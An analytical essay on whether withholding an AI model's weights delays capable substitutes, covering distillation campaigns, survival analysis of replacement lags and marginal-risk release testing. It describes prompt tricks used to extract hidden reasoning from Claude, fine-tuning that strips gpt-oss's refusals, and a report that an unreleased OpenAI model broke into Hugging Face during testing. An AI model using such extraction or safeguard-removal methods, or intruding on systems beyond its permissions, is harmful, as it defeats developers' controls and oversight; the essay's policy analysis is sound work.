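Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot published a better open model 148 days later. That interval doesn't show how long the public would have waited for such a model if Anthropic had told nobody about Fable 5. Moonshot's engineers knew throughout those months that such a model was possible, and for much of that time they could have used Fable 5 through resellers.

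How much this matters depends on what the developer would have done instead. If it had withheld the weights but sold access to the model, rivals could still have seen and queried it, so the usual lag behind closed models is a fair guide to how long a replacement would have taken. If it had kept the model secret, the usual lag is probably too short an estimate. Replacement times after open releases have a further problem, because rivals can study and copy the published weights.

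### What rivals learn, and when they give up

Other labs learn from a successful model that the goal is reachable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, some with several times less computing power.

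These examples are suggestive, but some of the followers may already have been working on the same idea. A lab that was halfway to a reasoning model when o1 appeared would have finished at about the same time without it. The very short waits are better evidence for the inevitability argument. Epoch AI assumes that a training run takes about three months. Xiaomi's open model overtook Kimi K3 after 56 days, so Xiaomi had probably started training it before Moonshot published anything. Kimi K3's weights might have helped Xiaomi finish its model, but they can't be the reason Xiaomi built one.

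Papers and code also shorten the wait, as OpenAI's published code did for Leahy's copy of GPT-2.

Other effects make rivals look slower than they would have been. Suppose a lab would have published its own model in month 4, but drops the project because an equally good one is now free. Another company publishes a substitute in month 9. The record shows a nine-month wait, although the public would have waited only four months if the first developer had not released its model. Jack Clark suspects that publishing GPT-2 at once might have had this effect. Labs rarely announce the projects they drop, so it is hard to know how common this is.

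Launch schedules make these timelines somewhat imprecise. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that labs launch models only every few weeks or months. A rival may therefore have had the ability for some time before anyone could measure it.

### The distillation accusations

Distillation is the best-documented way that one company's model speeds up the development of another's. The most useful outputs to train on include the model's reasoning, which American companies usually hide. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) describes another case, in which someone told the model it was a translator and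 asked it to translate its working memory into Japanese.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

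By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese labs. Сизов reports that Anthropic counted nearly 200 million exchanges and tied 151 million of them to Alibaba.

The US government made similar accusations. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3 (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of making distillation the core of their strategy (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026).

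None of the three labs named in February had responded publicly to Anthropic's accusation when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba didn't answer a Chinese newspaper's questions about an earlier accusation in June.

On 27 July, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the Americans had no evidence and were ignoring the "extremely short interval" between American and Chinese releases, and added that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September the ministry defended distillation as a common and neutral technique, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses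 US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

The ministry has a point about Kimi K3. Moonshot announced it only 37 days after Fable 5 came out, and Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for part of that time. Nathan Lambert concludes from the dates that Fable 5 probably had no impact on Kimi K3 (*How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*). MiniMax's quick switch shows that a lab can start collecting data from a new model within a day, so Moonshot could have used some Fable 5 data in the last stage of training. But five weeks is too short for most of Kimi K3's abilities to have come from Fable 5.

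The agencies' account of DeepSeek has a similar problem. They list 12 models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several others on the list existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Even so, most of the models on the list can't help explain how R1 caught up with o1-preview in 130 days.

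### How much time did distillation save?

There doesn't seem to be a good estimate in months. The agencies refer to "significantly shorter AI development timelines", but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic has quantified distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) says that measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Researchers have neither the model nor the data, and the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't show the effect either. Chinese models are closest to American ones in science and coding, but this could be because those skills are easy to distil or because Chinese companies care most about them.

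CNAS, a Washington think tank, still considers distillation a major threat. It argues that companies in such a competitive market would be unlikely to run these campaigns if they gained nothing from them. That is probably true, but a campaign could be worth running even if it saved only a few weeks.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) made the comparison on a much smaller scale, using Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Training on worked answers from three commercial models raised its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on questions and bare answers raised it to only 3%. But on MATH, a harder set, the model scored between 12% and 16% with worked answers and 11% with bare answers. Some of the gain on GSM8K may have come from learning how to set out an answer. A far larger model that is already good at maths might not gain as much.

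In February, Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the Chinese companies Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens (short pieces of text). Olmo 3, an American open model, used 20 billion in the comparable stage of its training. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but doubted that anyone could easily translate the benefit into a time gap. He has since argued that distillation is becoming less important because labs now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

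Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation lets a lab match the broad abilities of a leading model with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less, which is roughly the computing disadvantage that many Chinese labs have. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre at Georgetown University, told senators that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese labs keep up (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, doesn't think losing distillation would massively hamper these labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing it would set them back temporarily, with the independent start-ups affected most.

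If these outside analysts are right, distillation shortened the recorded lags, but Chinese labs would eventually have caught up without it. If distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, as the agencies say, catching up without it would have taken much longer, but the public evidence for their claim is weaker.

Distillation also affects whether the later model is a full substitute. A White House memo in April claimed that distilled models look comparable on selected tests but don't match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had recently stopped being consistently true, and gives GLM 5.1's hacking skills as an example.

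A developer that sells access to a model helps its rivals build the substitute, even if it never publishes the weights, because they can distil it. Once one lab has published a distilled model, others can distil that one freely, as CNAS points out. By contrast, Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public can't use.

### Models that nobody has matched

The average time rivals take to match a model can be far off if it leaves out the models that nobody has matched. In an invented example, ten developers each released a closed model two years ago. Rivals matched six of the models after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 months, and have not matched the other four after 24 months.

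The mean wait for the six is 30/6, or 5 months. Counting the other four at 24 months each gives (30 + 96)/10, or 12.6 months. The true average must be at least that high, because those four waits aren't over.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They use survival analysis, which treats an unfinished wait as "at least this long" instead of ignoring it. The standard method, named after Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, goes through the waits from shortest to longest. At each match, it calculates what share of the models with waits at least that long remain unmatched.

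Suppose that two of the four unmatched models came out only four and a half months ago. They still count for the matches at 2, 3 and 4 months, which leave 70% of the models unmatched. After that nobody knows what will happen to them, so they leave the calculation:

| Month of match | Models still waiting | Share that stay unmatched | Estimated share unmatched so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
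| 3 | 9 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 5 | 5 | 4/5 | 56% |
| 6 | 4 | 3/4 | 42% |
| 10 | 3 | 2/3 | 28% |

The final figure would have been 25% if the two new models had been left out from the start, and 40% under the assumption that nobody will match them.

The method also shows how far ahead the data can support an exact estimate. In the original example, with all ten models two years old, the average is exactly 12.6 months if the developer cares only about the first 24 months. The calculation of expected harm needs this kind of average. If the developer cares about the first 36 months, the average could be anywhere from 12.6 months, if rivals match the last four models tomorrow, to 17.4 months, if they never match them.

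Those four probably differ from the rest. If rivals had kept matching models at the rate of the first ten months, the chance of four models then going 14 months without a match would be less than 1%. The four may be harder to build, or other labs may consider them too dangerous to publish. A developer who uses the average should ask which group its own model resembles.

Survival analysis assumes that the models that drop out would have had the same prospects as the ones that stay. A developer may publish its model before a rival can, as OpenAI eventually did with GPT-2. If the developer chose that date because it saw a rival coming, the assumption fails. The method also can't remove the effects of demonstrations or distillation, because those effects are already part of the waits it describes.

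### Face search

Large companies sometimes withhold a technology for years. In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said the company had built a tool for identifying people from photographs and decided not to release it. Kashmir Hill later reported in *The New York Times* that Facebook's engineers had a working prototype of such a tool by early 2017. Facebook didn't release it to the public either.

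In January 2020, more than eight years after Schmidt's remark, Hill revealed that a small start-up called Clearview AI had collected more than three billion photographs from the internet and was selling face search to American police forces. But FindFace, a Russian app, had let people identify strangers on the social network VKontakte since 2016, only about five years after the remark.

Face search is good evidence against the idea that somebody always publishes within months. The companies best able to build it held it back, and apparently nobody offered a comparable tool for years. Smaller companies eventually released it, which shows that restraint by the leading companies isn't enough. By then, face recognition had become much more accurate and cheaper to build. Clearview sold its tool as a service that it could refuse to provide, so the public waited even longer for an open version.

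The case is famous partly because Schmidt talked about the tool and Clearview later built one. If a company quietly shelves an invention and nobody else makes it, it won't appear on any list of such cases. Long waits are therefore probably more common than they are among the known examples.

### Discoveries made more than once

Sociologists have studied a similar question in science for a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries, such as calculus, that two or more people had made independently. They argued that once a culture has the necessary knowledge and tools, somebody is likely to make the discovery.

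In 1961, Robert Merton argued that many discoveries with only one discoverer would have had more if others hadn't stopped working on the problem when they read the published result. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 discoveries that more than one person or group made independently, including 179 made by two and 51 made by three. A lab might likewise drop its model when a free one comes out.

These lists can't show how likely it was that someone else would have made a particular discovery, because they include only discoveries that someone else did make. Estimating that chance would also require counting the discoveries that only one person or group made.

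Derek de Solla Price suggested a way around this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples. On average, 368 apples have no man reaching for them, 368 have one, 184 have two and 61 have three. The last two figures are fairly close to Merton's 179 and 51. If discoveries work like this, about 42% of those made (264 of 632) are made more than once.

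That is a reason to be wary of the word "inevitable", but it isn't a base rate for AI. Other statistical models could fit the same few numbers. AI labs also chase the same benchmarks and customers rather than choosing goals at random, so a better general model should have more independent inventors than in Price's apple analogy, while an unusual ability that few customers want could have fewer. An independent discovery may come much later, too. Some of the discoveries on these lists were made within days of each other, and others many years apart.

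Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a better way to observe the losers of a race. *Scooped!* uses the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit protein structures, often before their papers come out. The deposit dates show when two teams had solved the same structure independently. The losing teams were only about 2.5% less likely to publish, although their papers got about 20% fewer citations.

This suggests that people rarely abandon nearly finished work because someone beat them to it. But Hill and Stein could count only the teams that got far enough to deposit a structure, so they missed any that gave up earlier. AI companies may also give up more easily than these teams, because the second-best open model may attract very few users, while a second paper on a protein still confirms the first.

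### What better evidence would look like

A confidential register of AI projects could give researchers the kind of evidence that Hill and Stein got from deposit dates. Developers would record when they start a large training run, what they expect the model to do, whether they plan to publish the weights and, if they cancel the project, why. An independent body could keep the details secret and publish only totals. Researchers could then check whether rivals had started before a demonstration, and how many stopped after a free model came out. The register should cover small teams, since two master's students with borrowed computers were the first to publish an equivalent of GPT-2. Such teams would be the hardest to include, so cloud companies might have to report them.

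Before they decide whether to publish a model's weights, developers could also write down the chance of a substitute within 3, 6, 12 and 24 months if they publish, and again if they don't. They would have to name the test that the substitute must pass, because the answer can depend on the test, as it did for GLM-5.2. Only one set of forecasts could be scored for each model. But some developers will publish and others won't, so scores across many models would show who forecasts well in both situations. Those forecasters would deserve more trust about the choices that developers didn't make.

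Researchers could learn more by comparing how quickly rivals match abilities that labs published, sold or kept secret. Labs would have to record privately when they first reached each ability and reveal the dates later. If rivals take four months to match the abilities they can query and nine months to match the secret ones, demonstrations and distillation may explain part of the difference. But labs tend to hide their most dangerous or valuable work, which may be harder to match whether or not it is secret. For harmless abilities, labs could remove this bias by randomly choosing which to publish now and which to hold for six months. The results still might not apply to dangerous abilities, which fewer rivals may be willing to publish.

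## How have release tests and safety rules adopted the argument?

Developers can test the claim that a release changes little by comparing the new model's scores with those of models people can already download, which is called a test of marginal risk. OpenAI ran such a test before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Its safety rules also allow it to relax its safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

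### Six steps for measuring marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method based on the way security experts analyse threats to computer systems. (Some of them worked at EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Meta, which publish open models.) For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. Describe the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
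2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence of how much harm open models add, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to the new harm.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues assessed the marginal risk of two kinds of misuse and got opposite results. They judged it low for finding software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could run the same tools first, and there was no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model this way. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop already made such images possible, but people could now adapt an open image model to depict a particular person and share the adapted model with unskilled users. Many of these models ran on a phone or a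 laptop, so nobody could realistically stop them from spreading.

Low estimates can go out of date quickly. The low estimate for software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Just over two years later, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which some security researchers thought was nearly as good at finding flaws as the model Anthropic was holding back.

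Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those studies hadn't shown that open models add risk, not that the studies were wrong. Whether such thin evidence favours publishing or waiting depends on whether critics must show that a release adds harm or developers must show that it doesn't. The six-step framework doesn't settle who has that burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues also say it can't be the only basis for a release decision, because it has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits.

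### What if the baseline is a model expected soon?

The framework allows comparisons with "possibly hypothetical" baselines. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a more restricted release, such as access through an online service. A developer could instead use the open models it expects rivals to publish as the baseline, which would turn the test of marginal risk into a test of the inevitability argument.

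Steps 2 and 3 then become forecasts, which have to be for the same date. A developer that combines next year's models with this year's defences will overestimate the harm that would happen anyway, and so underestimate the harm its own release adds. In step 4, the added harm lasts only until the substitute arrives. Step 5 has to include the time defenders lose when the model comes out early, and step 6 the chance that no substitute arrives.

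Suppose criminals using existing open models carry out 100 successful attacks a month, and a new model would raise this to 130. Releasing it adds 30 attacks a month, or 360 over the year before the model becomes obsolete. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in four months, the release adds only 120. If the developer is 70% sure of that, and thinks that otherwise nobody will publish one within the year, the expected number of added attacks is 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 360, or 192. The developer gets the figure of 30 a month from the marginal-risk test, and uses the forecast of a rival's release to decide how many months to count.

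Developers could also abuse the forecast. If two labs each have such a model and each uses the other's as its baseline, both can report that their own model adds nothing. Both then publish, and attacks rise to 130 a month. The same problem arises in the release game. A regulator could avoid it by letting developers use only models whose weights are already public as baselines.

Two developers may pick different models to compare with. Zhang (2026) warns in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that marginal-risk results can mislead because they need shared baselines, which are often hard to establish.

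### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Developers had usually tested how often an open model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will retrain. So the OpenAI team retrained its own model as an attacker might before releasing it. The team assumed the attacker had skilled engineers and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

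The team trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models further by rewarding it for answering harmful requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, with little loss of ability. The team then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

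On biology, the team compared the result with those from three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and from a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse. The non-profit SecureBio helped with another set of tests.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against open models | Against o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit knowledge that experts rarely write down | About level with Kimi K2 | One point better |
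| Finding mistakes in published protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Worse |
| Long answers about making a biological weapon | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting 52 unpublished protocols | Clearly better than all three | Worse |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing | About level |

The retrained model scored higher than human experts on the long-answer questions but lower than them at finding mistakes in protocols. Without the extra training and the browser, gpt-oss was matched or nearly matched by another open model on most of the tests.

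The comparison was uneven because the team had retrained only its own model. The rival models would probably have scored higher after the same retraining, so the test made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. This strengthens the case that the release added little, but it also means the existing open models were probably more dangerous than they appeared in the test.

For hacking, OpenAI's case for release was instead that gpt-oss was too weak to be very dangerous, whatever other open models could do. The team compared gpt-oss only with o3, which matched or beat every version of it. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero without hints. The extra training barely helped, because gpt-oss mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early on a good approach. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each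 professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

The comparison with o3 also tested gpt-oss against an absolute threshold. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below the level it calls High, at which a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm. If gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below that level too.

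Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but didn't significantly advance the frontier. They say these findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. OpenAI was judging its own product, though the paper reports the test on which gpt-oss clearly beat the open models. The researchers also acknowledge that their training data were limited, with no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software, and that an attacker with better tools might get more out of the model.

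On most of these tests, OpenAI didn't need the inevitability argument because a substitute already existed. The exception was the set of unpublished protocols, where the argument would have required forecasting when another open model would catch up. The paper contains no such forecast.

### Rules that respond to a rival's release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards before the company releases any model with High capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. But if another developer releases such a model "without instituting comparable safeguards", OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and there are three conditions:

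- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI's announcement of the framework summarized the policy as "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

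The clause is narrower than the inevitability argument because it applies only once a rival has released its model, not when someone predicts it will. In this respect it resembles a promise not to go first. It also gives OpenAI little justification for publishing its own weights, since one open release could hardly be more protective than another of a model with the same abilities.

For OpenAI's closed models, however, the conditions are easiest to meet when the rival has published its model's weights. Attackers can strip the safeguards from an open model, so almost any safeguard on a closed one is more protective. Once a dangerous model is freely available, OpenAI can also plausibly say that relaxing its own rules adds little to the overall risk. Public notice is then the most valuable of the three conditions, because it lets outsiders challenge that judgement.

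A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary launch are sufficient, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments". The three conditions don't apply to that judgment, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major launches.

The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face during testing, and another, Astra, looked as though it might have reached Critical, the level above High, in hacking. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds on 1 September, when it confirmed that Astra had reached Critical, according to its *Path to Astra*.

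Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is less explicit about rivals. Meta bases its thresholds on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe and on the "level of uplift" it gives an attacker. These criteria can lead to different conclusions. If an attacker who already has one model uses a second, identical one, the second contributes as much to the attack as the first would have, but gives the attacker no uplift.

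Meta's plans for its next open models seem closer to a marginal test. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta wanted to make sure the models didn't add new levels of safety risk before releasing them. Outsiders may not be able to check how Meta applies that standard. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its then-current safety framework.

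The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, has a provision on models that are "similarly safe or safer". OpenAI applies this provision in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Every six months it decides whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models, and it won't consider an update necessary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer".

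The exemption saves paperwork. Unlike the clause about rivals, which applies because someone else has released a dangerous model, it covers a model because that model is about as safe as another. Standards could still slip if a company compared each model only with the one before it. Comparing every model with one that has had a full assessment would prevent this.

### How small increases add up

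Marginal-risk tests can miss a large increase in risk that builds up through a series of small ones, because each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, raises this objection, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) repeat it in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. In the gpt-oss paper, Wallace and colleagues similarly warned that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels "even without any clear step change improvements".

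Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 5% above what is already available. After the first release the risk is 1.05 times its original level, and after the second it is 1.05², or about 1.10 times. After twenty releases it is

1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65

times the original level, although every release passed the test. The allowance itself grows as well. The twentieth release may add 12.6% of the original risk, two and a half times as much as the first. If such releases came every two months, all this would take just over three years.

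This can happen even if nobody chooses a 5% allowance. Wallace and colleagues report that the uncertainty on some of their tests was several percentage points wide. A developer using tests like these could honestly find no clear difference between its model and the best existing one, and so could each of the next nineteen developers.

Better defences can slow the increase. If they cut the risk by 3% between releases, the risk after twenty releases is 1.44 times the original level instead of 2.65 times. A cut of about 4.8% each time would stop the growth. The objection is therefore strongest where defences improve slowly, as Amodei expects in biology.

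The baseline for hacking has already risen a lot. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, gpt-oss couldn't complete a simulated network attack without hints. By July 2026, Kimi K3 was getting about halfway through AISI's simulated attack on average. The two tests differ, and there is no sign that marginal-risk testing caused the change. But a developer that compares its model with the best open one can now justify releasing something much more dangerous than it could have in 2025.

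### Fixed limits

An alternative is to measure every release against a fixed baseline. Defenders of marginal-risk testing reply that this would block releases that add no risk. Suppose a regulator lets the total risk rise to 1.5 times its 2025 level. Eight releases that each raise the total by 5% would bring it to 1.48 times that level, but a ninth would bring it to 1.55 and exceed the limit. If a developer in another country publishes the ninth model anyway, every later model with the same abilities will fail the test, even an exact copy that nobody would be safer for blocking.

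That reply is right about exact copies, but few releases are exact copies. A model with the same scores may be cheaper to run or easier to retrain, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their test scores don't measure such differences.

A combined rule could deal with both problems. A developer could publish a model below the fixed limit after ordinary testing, but would have to show that a model above it adds almost nothing to what is already public. Failing to detect a difference wouldn't be enough. If the rule allowed at most a 1% increase in risk per release, twenty releases would raise the risk by at most 22% instead of 165%, but testers would need much more precise tests than OpenAI had for gpt-oss.

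OpenAI already uses fixed baselines for part of its framework. It classifies a model as High capability in biology if the model gives a novice meaningful help compared with "tools available in 2021". A rival's release can't change what was available in 2021, so it can't take a model out of the High category. But it can still lead OpenAI to require weaker safeguards for that model. The fixed baseline therefore prevents the gradual slide in how OpenAI classifies models, but not in the safeguards it requires.

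Özcan and colleagues propose basing decisions about how openly to release a model on its demonstrated safety, not on precedent or commercial pressure. But safety is hard to demonstrate. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Comparing two models is easier than proving that one of them is safe, which helps explain the appeal of marginal-risk tests.

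### Z.ai's framework and a running total

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework combines both kinds of test. Developers compare a new model, including versions that attackers have retrained, with existing tools. They also check it against "red lines" for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. If the model crosses one, they suspend the release, however little the model adds to what existing tools can do. For models that are risky but tolerable, the framework recommends staged or restricted access. Its example is GLM-5.3. Z.ai let vetted security partners test the model first, then opened its online service, and published the weights last.

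To address the ratchet, the framework recommends that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. It also recommends setting thresholds according to how much harm society can absorb, so better defences could justify releasing a more capable model. This partly answers the complaint that a fixed limit is too rigid.

But the amount of testing still depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model more capable than those gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them gets only light checks. As closed models improve, a model with the same abilities would need less and less testing without becoming any safer. The red lines would still apply in principle, but light testing might not reveal that a model had crossed one.

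A cumulative review is also hard for one company to do alone. Developers would have to add up the effects of each other's releases, which only makes sense if they test for the same kind of attacker. Zhang proposes that they specify the attacker before testing begins, including skills, money, organisation and available time. This would make companies' results easier to compare.

A shared limit on added risk, however, would give each company a reason to release its model early, before rivals used up the allowance. If all developers together may raise the risk by 50%, the first eight releases in the example use nearly all of that. A regulator could reduce the rush by reserving part of the allowance for releases with unusually large public benefits, but it would need authority over developers in several countries.
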